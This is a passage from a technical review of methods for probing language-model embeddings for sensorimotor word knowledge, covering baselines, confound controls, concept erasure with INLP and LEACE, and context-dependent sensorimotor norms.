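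*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) provides a useful example of the last two. Its probes predict whether transplanting a model's internal state from one point in a chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing the position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

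In the made-up vocabulary of 10 foods and 90 other words described earlier, a probe that only separated foods from the rest had an R² of 0.92. Shuffling the ratings within each group would leave that score almost unchanged, so very little of it would be evidence about taste beyond the category.

### A nonsense target that scores almost as well

*Prediction is not Explanation* (Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to sensorimotor probing so far. The researchers took input-layer vectors from the smaller BERT, averaged them over word pieces, and trained probes on McRae's, Buchanan's and Binder's norms. They used partial least squares and a small neural network, with ten-fold cross-validation, and the two methods gave nearly identical results once their size was tuned. Many earlier studies had used too many components. With 300 components, the McRae probe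 scored 0.79 on its training words but only 0.24 on new ones.

For the McRae and Buchanan property lists, the score was F1@10, which combines the share of a word's ten highest-predicted properties that are correct with the share of its true properties that appear among those ten. For the Binder ratings, the score was a rank correlation.

Herasimchyk and colleagues then replaced the real norms with targets that BERT's embeddings shouldn't encode. One contained random numbers. Another gave each word random properties but kept the number of properties the same. A third replaced every rating with the difference in length between the word and the feature's name. "Lemon" has five letters, so it scores 0 for "taste" and 6 for "temperature". They also predicted each set of norms from itself, to find the highest score the method could reach with perfect information.

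| Target | McRae (F1) | Buchanan (F1) | Binder (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real norms | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Real norms, predicted from themselves | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Shuffled properties | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Shuffled properties, predicted from themselves | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| Length differences | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Random numbers | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The 0.71 does not show that BERT understands how letter counts relate to feature names, and Herasimchyk and colleagues argue that the 0.74 for the real ratings is no better evidence of sensory knowledge.

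Whether this follows depends on which correlation they computed, which they don't state explicitly. They write that the measure compares "feature rankings" and that the length target puts many features "on equal ranks". Both phrases suggest they ranked the features within each word. If so, a probe can score well by predicting the same average profile for every word.

The length target has a strong average profile because feature names such as "communication" and "consequential" are much longer than most words, while "face" and "pain" are not. If the test words have four to eight letters, with equal numbers of each length, and the target uses the names of all 65 Binder features, a probe that predicts the same average profile for every word reaches a mean rank correlation of 0.55 with the true profiles, without any information about the word. The correlation is 0.22 for four-letter words, 0.67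 for five, 1.00 for six, 0.67 for seven and 0.18 for eight. Binder's words vary more in length, which would probably lower the mean.

The average profile therefore probably accounts for much of the 0.71, but not all. The rest may reflect real information about length. Frequent words tend to be short, so a vector that records a word's frequency also contains some information about its length.

Predicting the length target from itself scored 0.73, which is harder to explain. Feature names have only about ten different lengths, so this target has about ten distinct columns, and a linear map with 20 components could copy them exactly. Ties would lower the rank correlation of a perfect copy only to about 0.96. Part of the result may therefore come from how the study computed the score.

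### What neighbourhood accuracy adds

Herasimchyk and colleagues also tested whether the predictions preserve similarities between words. For each word, they found the ten nearest neighbours in the target norms and counted how many were also among the ten nearest in the predictions.

| Target | McRae | Buchanan | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real norms | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Length differences | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
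| Shuffled properties | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Random numbers | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

This measure clearly separates the real Binder ratings from the nonsense ones. It also supports the average-profile explanation. All words of the same length have identical profiles in the length target, so a probe that had recovered length well would have found most of the neighbours, as predicting that target from itself did, with a score of 0.95.

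The scores for shuffled and random targets look like chance. A Binder test fold contains about 54 words, so if the neighbours come from the same fold, guessing would score 10/53, or 0.19. The same calculation gives 0.02 for Buchanan's larger set. The real Binder ratings got 51 percent of the way from chance to the highest score the method could reach, and the length target got 14 percent of the way.

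In a follow-up, *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) restate the critique more strongly. They write that shuffled features scored nearly as well as the real ones, and they call the shuffled features' neighbourhood accuracy competitive. The earlier figures, which they repeat, don't support this, because shuffling lowers the Binder correlation from 0.74 to 0.30 and neighbourhood accuracy to chance level.

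### How far the critique reaches

The critique is right about correlations across features. On dense ratings such as Binder's, a high value by itself isn't evidence of word-specific knowledge.

Scores on property lists also need a ceiling and a baseline. Two thirds of the McRae properties belong to a single word, so no probe can learn them from other words. The highest possible score is therefore 0.27, which makes 0.25 better than it looks. If shuffling had made all 2,526 properties equally common, any one prediction would have been right about 0.5 percent of the time. The probe probably reached 0.10 on shuffled properties because it predicted those that had stayed common, which is again a kind of average profile.

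Herasimchyk and colleagues also gave the McRae words random categories, so that a raven might become a fruit or a building, and F1 fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. This small drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because they left all other properties intact. A raven has three category properties in these norms, and the average word has about 13 properties in total, so randomizing the categories could have only a limited effect on the overall score. Scoring the category properties separately would have been a better test.

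The critique applies much less to scores computed across words, such as Chersoni and colleagues' 0.77 and Chen and colleagues' 0.62, because a probe cannot raise these scores by predicting the average profile.

Herasimchyk and colleagues conclude more broadly that such mappings reveal similarities between words rather than individual properties, since two words can be close for many different reasons. A score across words for taste alone concerns one property, but it could come from something that correlates with taste, such as being a food, and no control for memorization can rule that out.

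### Comparing distances without a probe

Representational similarity analysis avoids the problem of a probe's own learning by not training one. If d is the distance between two words, x their embeddings and y their ratings, the correlation described earlier is

RSA = corr[d(xᵢ, xⱼ), d(yᵢ, yⱼ)] over all pairs i < j

In a made-up example, four words have these taste and hearing ratings: (5, 0) for "lemon", (4, 0) for "vinegar", (0, 5) for "thunder" and (0, 1) for "carpet". The words form six pairs. The rating distances below are straight-line distances, and the embedding distances are invented.

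| Pair | Rating distance (rank) | Embedding distance (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| lemon–vinegar | 1.0 (1) | 0.30 (1) |
| thunder–carpet | 4.0 (2) | 0.90 (6) |
| vinegar–carpet | 4.1 (3) | 0.60 (2) |
| lemon–carpet | 5.1 (4) | 0.70 (3) |
| vinegar–thunder | 6.4 (5) | 0.75 (4) |
| lemon–thunder | 7.1 (6) | 0.80 (5) |

The squared differences between the ranks add up to 20, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 20 / (6 × 35) = 0.43. The embeddings put five of the pairs in the right order. The sixth is misplaced because "thunder" and "carpet" occur in very different texts, although people rate both as having no taste.

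The pairs aren't independent, since each word appears in several of them. The 534 Binder words form 142,311 pairs, and treating these as independent would make even a correlation of 0.01 look highly significant. A proper test shuffles the words, recomputes the correlation each time, and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the real one. The four words in the example have only 24 possible orders, so the test could never give a p-value below about 0.04 for them.

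Chronis, Mahowald and Erk (2023) made a related comparison in *A Method for Studying Semantic Construal in Grammatical Constructions*. They took over a million pairs of occurrences of the same noun and correlated the cosine between the BERT vectors with the similarity of the two dictionary senses. The correlation was 0.41 for vectors straight from BERT's eighth layer. Mapping the vectors onto psychological norms with a trained probe barely improved the result on this task, giving a correlation of 0.42 at best.

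RSA can miss a property that a probe recovers, as in the earlier example where differences in word frequency outweighed differences in taste. Reweighting the embedding's directions could improve the match, but this would mean training a probe again, which would also need new test words. A correlation over whole profiles also doesn't show which sense is responsible, and much of it can come from broad categories such as food.

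The choice of distance also matters, because cosine distance ignores the overall strength of the ratings and Euclidean distance does not. For example, a word rated (4, 2) on two senses and one rated (0.4, 0.2) have a cosine distance of zero, even though people experience the first much more strongly through those senses.

### A set of controls for one study

Suppose a researcher trains a ridge probe to predict Lancaster taste ratings from BERT's type vectors and measures R² on held-out words. The numbers below are invented, and every row uses the same words, folds and type of probe.

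| Analysis | R² | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| BERT vectors, real ratings | 0.55 | The result to explain |
| Ratings shuffled among all words | 0.00 | No sign of a leak. A value reliably above zero would invalidate the main result |
| Random vectors, real ratings | −0.02 | As expected, since random vectors say nothing about new words |
| One arbitrary rating per word family | 0.03 | The probe gains little by copying from relatives. A high value would call for a stricter split |
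| Fully untrained BERT, same sentences | 0.15 | Some of the signal is available from word pieces and nearby words. A value near 0.55 would mean that training added little |
| BERT's trained input layer | 0.45 | Most of the result doesn't depend on the later layers |
| Ratings shuffled within categories | 0.40 | Recognizing categories could account for 0.40, and the remaining 0.15 is evidence of finer knowledge |
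| Word length as the target | 0.30 | The vectors carry information about length, so the researcher should check that they predict taste beyond what length predicts |

The control scores overlap, so subtracting all of them from the main result would make no sense. For example, an untrained BERT may pick up some of the same food words that the category control detects.

Adding a learning curve only requires repeating the main analysis with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 words to train the probe. If trained and untrained vectors reach similar final scores but the trained ones need far fewer words to get there, training the vectors has made taste easier to extract.

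RSA can then show whether taste also shapes the distances between words. If its correlation is near zero while the probe scores 0.55, the vectors contain taste information in directions that contribute little to those distances. If RSA is high and the probe's score is low, the probe is the first thing to check, because too strong a penalty or too small a training set can lower its score even when the distances clearly reflect taste.

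## Ruling out confounds and testing whether the model uses the information

A probe can predict taste ratings just by recognizing foods, even if it passes every check on what the probe itself learns. Several other properties of words also vary with sensorimotor ratings, and researchers need to check each one separately. If the probe still predicts the ratings after all these checks, that doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers can test that only by changing the vectors.

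### What the probe might be reading instead

Concreteness is the degree to which a word refers to something people can experience directly. "Lemon" scores higher than "justice" on concreteness, vision and touch, so a probe that only separated concrete words from abstract ones would predict vision and touch ratings fairly well. For interoception, the confound can work in reverse, because abstract words often score high on it. Researchers can reduce the confound by evaluating the probe only on concrete nouns, or by having it predict the difference between two ratings, such as touch minus vision. Concreteness raises both ratings, so subtracting one from the other partly cancels its effect.

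Concreteness overlaps with perceptual content, so correcting for it also removes some of what the study set out to measure. In *comp-syn*, Srinivasa Desikan, Hull and colleagues (2020) built word vectors from the colours in Google Image search results, and these predicted concreteness ratings more accurately than Word2Vec did. It therefore makes sense to report the score both with and without the correction.

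Semantic category is the most serious confound for taste, hearing and hand action, because people taste foods, hear instruments and hold tools. Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest that sharing a category makes words, such as the names of two animals, similar in both the embeddings and the norms. Adding category labels to the analysis removes differences between categories, and holding out whole categories is a stricter test.

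Word frequency is an easy confound to overlook because raters aren't asked about it. It may track sensorimotor ratings, since common words often name everyday objects that people see and handle, and raters may give low scores to things they barely know. Researchers can control for log frequency, along with word length and number of senses. In Chen and colleagues' models of word recognition, length and frequency alone explained 41.0 percent of the variance in one measure of performance and 16.2 percent in the other, while a composite sensorimotor rating added only 1.1 and 2.1 percentage points.

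Part of speech matters most for the action dimensions, since verbs such as "kick" and "throw" name actions and most nouns don't. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) predicted a word's broad part of speech from BERT's vectors with 92 percent accuracy, so a probe could score well on the action dimensions partly by distinguishing verbs from nouns. Scoring nouns and verbs separately removes this advantage.

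Emotional tone can be mistaken for interoception. "Panic" and "grief" name emotions that people also feel in the body, and Ciani and colleagues' linear probes recovered emotion ratings well. Ratings of pleasantness and intensity can serve as controls, but words for unemotional bodily states, such as "thirsty" and "drowsy", provide a more direct test.

### Partial correlation and a confound-only probe

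A partial correlation measures how closely the predictions follow the human ratings once a confound has been accounted for in both. If y is the human rating, ŷ the prediction and z the confound,

r(y, ŷ | z) = [r(y, ŷ) − r(y, z)·r(ŷ, z)] / √[(1 − r(y, z)²)(1 − r(ŷ, z)²)]

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a probe's predictions of vision strength correlate with the human ratings at 0.70. Concreteness correlates with the ratings at 0.60 and with the predictions at 0.80. The partial correlation is then

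(0.70 − 0.60 × 0.80) / √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.22 / 0.48 = 0.46

If the predictions had correlated with the ratings only because both correlate with concreteness, the original correlation would have been 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 and the partial correlation would have been zero. The probe's predictions therefore contain information about the ratings beyond what concreteness explains.

Comparison with a confound-only baseline gives the same result in terms of explained variance. Concreteness alone explains 0.60² = 36 percent of the variance in the ratings, and adding the probe's predictions raises this to 49 percent, so the embedding adds 13 percentage points. The probe alone also explains 49 percent, which is almost four times what the embedding adds beyond concreteness.

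Both methods correct only for the confound as measured. If the concreteness ratings in the example had a reliability of 0.80, correcting for their noise would raise the two concreteness correlations to 0.67 and 0.89. The partial correlation would fall by a third, to 0.30, because that third was still due to concreteness. Curved relations cause a similar problem. If vision ratings rise steeply only among the most concrete words, a straight-line correction misses part of the pattern and leaves it in the probe's score. The baseline should therefore be able to fit curves and should include all the confounds at once.

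### Holding out whole categories

Controlling for category labels removes only the differences that the labels capture. A label such as "food" doesn't separate fruit from cheese, so a probe could still benefit from that distinction. In a held-out-category test, the researcher trains the probe on all but one category and then uses it to predict the ratings of words in that category.

Holding out all foods would make taste nearly impossible to test, because few of the remaining words would have high taste ratings for the probe to learn from. Holding out one kind of food or drink at a time, as in the earlier example with fruits, is more informative. For hearing, the training and test categories can differ more, since a probe can train on instruments and animals and then predict ratings for weather and machines. If it gives "thunder" and "drill" high scores, those scores can't come from recognizing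 the words as instruments or animals.

The average prediction for the held-out category shows whether the probe places it at the right level, for instance whether it rates drinks as strongly tasted. The correlation between predictions and ratings within the category shows whether the probe also orders its members correctly, with "coffee" above "water". The average can be right merely because drinks appear in similar texts to soups. A high correlation within the category is harder to explain that way, but the correlation is noisier because the ratings span a narrow range.

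A lower score can also come from training on fewer words. To check this, the researcher can remove the same number of randomly chosen words instead and compare the two drops in score.

### Category and property in the studies of 2015 to 2018

The question of whether embeddings capture properties or just categories predates BERT. Rubinstein and colleagues (2015) compared how well word vectors predict taxonomic properties, such as being animate, and attributive ones, such as colour and size. According to *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), the vectors captured the taxonomic properties better.

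Lucy and Gauthier (2017), in *Are distributional representations ready for the real world?*, asked whether perceptual properties in particular are hard to recover. They formed their hypothesis using McRae's norms and tested it on the CSLB norms, a property list from Cambridge's Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain. They used 597 of its concepts and trained a separate classifier for each property that at least five concepts had. They scored each classifier by its F1 over all the concepts.

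Taxonomic and functional properties scored higher than perceptual ones with two of the three sets of static embeddings. The 95 percent interval for the difference in medians was 8 to 24 points for one version of GloVe and 7 to 21 for Word2Vec. It was −1 to 16 for the other version of GloVe, so that result was inconclusive. Scores varied widely within each group. For example, "is juicy" and "has whiskers" were among the easier perceptual properties, while "is chewy" and "is triangular" were among the harder ones. Many of the high-scoring visual properties were parts, such as legs or an engine, which often follow from an object's category.

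Lucy and Gauthier also examined whole concepts and found that a concept's properties tended to be harder to predict when the embeddings and the norms disagreed about which other concepts it resembles. This held after controlling for word frequency, number of senses, and how many properties people had listed. However, they seem to have computed the F1 scores on the same concepts they fitted the classifiers to, which would favour properties with few examples.

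Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, tried to distinguish whether word vectors encode a property or only reflect similarity between words. For each property, they averaged the Word2Vec vectors of words that have it and labeled the words nearest that average as having the property too. They compared this method with trained classifiers. If only the classifiers succeeded, they took this as a sign that the vectors encode the property itself. They also added negative examples that human judges had confirmed.

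The table gives their F1 scores. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the score for answering "yes" to every word.

| Property | Words with / without it | Nearest neighbours | Best classifier | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Red | 29 / 80 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Black | 42 / 89 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
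| Dangerous | 177 / 104 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

Sommerauer and Fokkens predicted that classifiers would fail on colours and on "made of wood", because texts seldom mention such properties, and succeed on properties that affect how things interact with the world. The prediction held for yellow and red but not for black and wood. They traced both exceptions to the categories the examples came from. Many of the black things were animals, and many of the things not made of wood were animals or foods, so a classifier could do well by telling these groups from the rest. A large gap between the classifier and the nearest neighbours therefore doesn't prove that the vectors encode the property.

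The last column also weakens the contrast between colour and danger. The classifier for "dangerous" covered 47 percent of the distance from always answering "yes" to a perfect score, and the one for "yellow" covered 39 percent, although the one for "red" covered only 21 percent. The individual words provide better evidence for danger, because the classifiers correctly labelled cocaine and oxycodone as dangerous even though weapons dominated the positive examples.

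Sommerauer and Fokkens also ran a test that came close to holding out a category. They trained classifiers on words that name only an animal or only a food, then tested them on a set that included words such as "chicken", which can name both. The F1 score was 0.88 for "is an animal" and 0.36 for "is food". Always answering "yes" would have scored 0.79 on either. The classifiers had followed each word's dominant meaning. Sommerauer and Fokkens called their results preliminary and planned larger datasets in which training and test words come from different categories.

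These studies used static embeddings, and BERT later did well on some perceptual ratings, such as taste in Turton and colleagues' study. Utsumi points out that Binder's ratings mostly measure how salient an attribute is rather than its value, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

### Erasing a property and watching the predictions

Elazar and colleagues' method, amnesic probing, tests whether a model uses a property to predict words. It erases the property from the model's vectors, continues the model's computation from the altered vectors, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become.

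They erased properties by iterative nullspace projection (INLP). This method trains a linear classifier to predict the property, then removes the direction w that the classifier uses:

x′ = x − (w·x / |w|²) w

It then trains a new classifier on the altered vectors, removes the directions that classifier uses, and repeats this until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label. With twelve parts of speech, each round removes up to twelve directions.

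Removing any directions from BERT's representations could lower its accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues compared erasing part of speech with removing an equal number of random directions. When BERT could see the word it had to predict, it was right 94.1 percent of the time. Erasing part of speech lowered this to 61.9 percent, and removing random directions lowered it to 89.7 percent. When they hid the word, which is closer to real prediction, accuracy fell from 57.0 percent to 33.3 percent with part of speech erased and to 54.6 percent with random directions removed.

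Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, yet erasing this information from the last layer slightly improved prediction of visible words, from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure (0.085). Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase result shows that a property can be easy to read from a layer yet unimportant to the model's predictions.

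INLP removes a great deal besides its target. The paper *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest linear edit that does the job, called least-squares concept erasure. Its main setting is categories, but it extends to continuous ratings when the measure is squared error. For a single rating, the formula simplifies to

x′ = x − Cov(x, ŷ)·(ŷ − ȳ) / Var(ŷ)

where ŷ is the prediction of an ordinary least-squares probe and ȳ is the average rating. Cov(x, ŷ)/Var(ŷ) is the amount by which each number in the vector typically changes when predicted taste rises by one point. If the probe puts "lemon" three points above average, LEACE subtracts three times that amount. Afterwards, no linear probe can predict taste with a lower squared error than guessing the average, at least on the words used for fitting.

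Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with INLP, LEACE and mean projection, a simpler method that removes the differences between the categories' average vectors. The results for erasing broad part of speech, with the word visible, were as follows:

| Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
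|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| INLP, repeated | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

The drop shrinks from 32 points to 4 as the method becomes more precise, so most of the original effect probably came from other information that INLP destroyed. For two finer-grained grammatical properties, repeated INLP did less harm than random removal. One of these runs applied 779 projections to 768-dimensional vectors, so hardly anything could have survived the random version.

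Precise erasure methods make the random control easier to pass. Removing 12 to 45 random directions never lowered BERT's score by more than half a point, so almost any meaningful direction would look important by comparison. A stronger control erases a different property that a probe can decode about as well.

Elazar and colleagues' second control gives the model the correct labels for the erased property and retrains its later layers. If accuracy recovers, they infer that losing that property was enough to explain the drop. In their study, accuracy for broad part of speech rose to 97.3 percent, which is higher than before the erasure, so the retraining itself must have helped. Recovery in this test is therefore weak evidence that the erasure was selective.

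Erasing a property from one layer may also have little effect if later layers can recover it. *LEACE* therefore erases part of speech at every layer in turn, fitting each edit to the vectors that the previous edits produce. In the smallest Llama model it tested, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. In the largest Pythia model, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits. Predicting from word frequencies alone would have given 2.66 bits, so the erasure probably removed more than the model's knowledge of grammar.

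### Why erasing taste also damages food

Even the smallest edit affects properties that correlate with its target. Words for foods have higher predicted taste than other words, so erasing taste with LEACE moves the two groups closer together. If the model then does worse at completing "A lemon is a kind of ___", the cause could be the loss of information about taste or about the food category.

For binary labels, a proof by He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, shows that no linear eraser can avoid this problem. In terms of taste, suppose that foods make up a share f₁ of strongly tasted words and f₀ of all others. Suppose also that an eraser has removed every average difference due to taste within foods and within non-foods. All foods, tasted or not, then have the average vector a, and all non-foods have the average vector b. The remaining difference between tasted and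 untasted words is

[f₁a + (1 − f₁)b] − [f₀a + (1 − f₀)b] = (f₁ − f₀)(a − b)

Foods are more common among tasted words, so f₁ and f₀ differ. The expression can therefore be zero only if a = b, in which case foods and non-foods would no longer differ on average. Erasing taste from the whole vocabulary must therefore either remove the linear signal for food or leave taste readable within foods, non-foods, or both.

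He and colleagues tested the consequences on images by applying LEACE to vectors from four vision models, using 85 pairs of attributes of celebrity faces. In all four models, the erased attribute remained detectable among faces that shared the other attribute. Their alternative erases the differences within each group and preserves the difference between groups. On chest X-rays, it restored most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE.

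The same approach should work for taste ratings. A researcher would estimate the directions in which the vectors vary with taste, separately within foods and within other categories, and erase only those directions. This would preserve the model's information that lemons are food but remove any linear information in the vectors about how strongly people taste different foods.

### The missing sensorimotor experiment

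No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have erased sensorimotor dimensions from a language model's vectors and measured the effect on its predictions. Gupta and colleagues and Chen and colleagues predict ratings without intervening. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) trains models further on the Lancaster ratings, which can show what a model can learn but not what it used before that training. The nearest test, in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025), removes sensory words from text and examines how closely the language model's representations match those of a vision model. This changes the input, so it doesn't show whether the model's predictions depend on a taste direction in its vectors.

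*LEACE* itself calls for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech, and the sensorimotor dimensions are good candidates. An experiment on taste and hearing could run as follows:

1. Fit one eraser for taste and one for hearing on the Lancaster norms, within categories, using vectors from sentences. The Binder words are too few for this, since an overfitted eraser would remove mostly noise.
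2. Check the erasers on new words. Probes for the erased sense should fall to about zero within each category, while probes for category, concreteness, frequency and the other sense should score almost as well as before.
3. Write sentences in which the missing word depends on the sense, such as "Thunder is something people usually ___" with "hear" and "taste" as the options. Add sentences about the same nouns that depend on category or general knowledge, such as "Lemons grow on ___".
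4. Erase at every layer, starting with the input, and record the change in log probability between the right option and the wrong one.
5. Repeat with random directions, and with a direction for an unrelated property, such as emotional tone, that a probe reads equally well.

The test sentences have to test the same property that the ratings measure. The Lancaster norms rate how strongly people experience a concept through taste, but not whether it tastes sweet or sour. Testing whether the model still describes a lemon as sour would therefore require an eraser fitted to ratings on a sweet–sour scale.

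The most convincing result would be a double dissociation, in which erasing taste information mainly lowers performance on the taste sentences and erasing hearing information mainly lowers it on the hearing sentences. General damage to the model couldn't easily produce that pattern. If performance fell just as much on the sentences about where lemons grow, the eraser probably removed knowledge of lemons in general. If performance didn't change on any of the sentences, the model might not use the information, or it might use a nonlinear form that LEACE leaves in place. A nonlinear probe on the erased vectors could show whether any such information remained.

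## Testing whether sensorimotor content changes with the sentence

The word "market" refers to something that smells in "fish market" but not in "stock market". A probe using static embeddings has to predict the same smell rating for the word in both phrases. If contextual embeddings carry sensorimotor knowledge, a probe using them should predict a higher rating in "fish market". Most probing studies average a word's vectors over many sentences, which hides this difference.

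The comparison also controls for the spelling, length and overall frequency of "market", which are the same in both phrases and so can't explain a difference between the predictions. This kind of comparison can work even if the word's meaning stays the same. In a 2022 preprint, Trott and Bergen point out that "She peeled the lemon" and "She put the lemon in the bag" bring different sensations to mind, although "lemon" means the fruit in both.

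### Ratings of the same word in four sentences

The test needs human ratings that can differ from sentence to sentence. Trott and Bergen (journal version August 2026) collected them for 112 ambiguous English words, each in four short sentences. They call the 448 sets of ratings contextualized sensorimotor norms. For "market", two sentences concern a place (fish market, flea market) and two finance (housing market, stock market).

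The method follows the Lancaster norms, except that raters saw the target word in bold within a sentence. The final sample was 283 students at one Californian university, who each rated about 60 sentences for either the six senses or the five body parts. Every sentence received at least ten ratings of each kind. The individual agreement figures given earlier, about 0.64 for perception and 0.47 for action, appear to pool all the dimensions. If so, raters would have scored above zero even if they agreed only that people see most things and taste few of them.

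Nobody rated the same word twice, so raters could not exaggerate the contrast between two uses. But different people rated a word's different sentences, which adds noise to comparisons between those sentences.

The ratings for the two places, the fish market and the flea market, stayed close to the Lancaster profile of "market", with a few sensible exceptions. The fish market differed on smell and on the mouth and throat, and the flea market differed on the foot and leg, presumably because people walk around it. The ratings for the housing market and the stock market were considerably lower than the Lancaster norms on nearly every dimension, especially vision.

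The largest single change was for "jam" in "It was a traffic jam", where one dimension, presumably taste, differed from the Lancaster rating by 4.25 points. If it was taste, "jam" by itself had a taste rating of at least 4.25, which means that almost all of the Lancaster raters had thought of the food.

The new ratings differed from the Lancaster norms by an average of 0.59 points per dimension, but some of this difference must come from using different raters. Comparing sentences within the new norms avoids that problem. Trott and Bergen measured the difference between two uses of a word on the dimension where they differed most. It averaged 1.79 points for unrelated meanings, such as the animal and the baseball "bat", 1.37 for related ones, such as a friendly lamb and a marinated lamb, and about 0.93 for two uses with the same meaning.

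Noise alone could produce most of that 0.93. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two averages of ten raters has a standard deviation of √(2/10) = 0.45. The largest of eleven such independent differences would average about 0.86. The evidence that meaning matters is therefore how far 1.79 and 1.37 exceed 0.93, not zero.

The Lancaster profiles reflect a word's dominant meaning more than its other meanings. In Trott and Bergen's data, this effect was statistically clear but small. Dominant meanings also tended to have higher ratings for vision and touch, though the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.17.

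### Comparing distances in twelve models

Trott and Bergen used the norms to compare two measures of how far apart two uses of a word are. Sensorimotor distance is the cosine distance between the human profiles for the two uses. Embedding distance is the cosine distance between a language model's vectors for the word in the two sentences. They computed embedding distance for 12 text-only models from the BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT families, and reported results from each model's best layer. All 12 process text in both directions, which matters because the word that determines the target word's meaning often comes after it.

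Four sentences form six pairs, so the 112 words gave 672 pairs. For each pair, the researchers tried to predict whether dictionaries list the two uses as different senses and how closely related people judge them to be. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people read one sentence and then decided whether a second sentence with the same ambiguous word made sense. They compared the predictions using the Akaike information criterion,

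AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

where k is the number of fitted parameters and L is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. A lower AIC is better, and the 2k term penalizes extra predictors. The researchers treated a difference of more than 4 as meaningful.

| What the distances predicted | Models where embedding distance beat sensorimotor distance | Models where adding sensorimotor distance to embedding distance helped |
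|---|---|---|
| Same or different sense | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Relatedness | 7 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Accuracy in the reading experiment | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Response time in the reading experiment | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

Embedding distance was usually the better single predictor, but for senses and relatedness, adding the human ratings improved the fit for every model. Trott and Bergen see this as support for hybrid theories of meaning.

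It would be easy to conclude as well that the embeddings lack the information in the ratings. But as the earlier example with word frequency showed, distances can hide information that a probe would recover. For two vectors of length 1,

1 − cos(x, y) = ½ Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

so each direction counts in proportion to the squared difference along it. If smell accounts for 1 percent of the squared difference between two uses of "market", it contributes 1 percent of the distance. The other 99 percent may reflect topic, grammar and anything else that differs between the sentences. Sensorimotor distance has no such ballast, since all eleven of its numbers concern perception or action.

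Adding a second measure can also help when both measure the same thing. Suppose that the two distances are noisy measures of one underlying difference in meaning, that each correlates with it at 0.7, and that people's relatedness judgements correlate with it at 0.8. If the errors are independent, either distance alone explains 31 percent of the variance in relatedness, and the two together explain 42 percent, only because combining them averages out some of the noise.

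The AIC threshold is also easy to pass with this many pairs. In a linear regression on 672 pairs, adding a predictor lowers AIC by more than 4 if it explains about 0.9 percent of the variance that the other predictors leave unexplained. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, although each sentence appears in three of them. The consistency across 12 models is weaker evidence than it looks, because every model was tested on the same words and the same human ratings.

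The reading experiment gives weaker support for sensorimotor distance, which helped in only about half of the models. One possible reason is that the relatedness and sensorimotor strength ratings both come from questionnaires, so the same habits of judgement may influence both without affecting how fast people read.

### Scoring only the shifts within a word

The 2022 preprint left open whether contextualized embeddings are sensitive enough to capture these differences, and suggested using the norms as a "challenge set" for models. A probe can address the question more directly than a cosine:

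1. Train a probe for each dimension on type vectors and Lancaster ratings, leaving out the 112 target words and their relatives.
2. Run the language model on the 448 sentences and apply the probe, without refitting it, to the target word's vector in each.
3. For each word and dimension, subtract the average of the four human ratings from each of them. Do the same with the four predictions.
4. Correlate the resulting human and predicted shifts over all the sentences, separately for each dimension.
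5. Shuffle the human ratings among the four sentences of each word and repeat the scoring many times, to find how high the correlation gets by chance.

Training on isolated words gives the probe thousands of examples, and it never has the chance to learn the quirks of the test ratings.

The subtraction in the third step makes the test specific to context. Suppose 75 percent of the variance in the sentence ratings lies between words and 25 percent within them. If a probe on a static embedding predicted every word's average perfectly, it would reach an R² of 0.75 on the 448 sentences without distinguishing between uses of the same word, but its predicted shifts would all be zero. Subtracting the averages also cancels any difference between the student raters and the Lancaster raters that affects a word's four sentences equally.

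The following ratings for the smell of "market" are invented:

| Context | Human rating | Prediction | Human shift | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish market | 3.6 | 2.2 | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| Flea market | 1.6 | 1.9 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Housing market | 0.4 | 1.6 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
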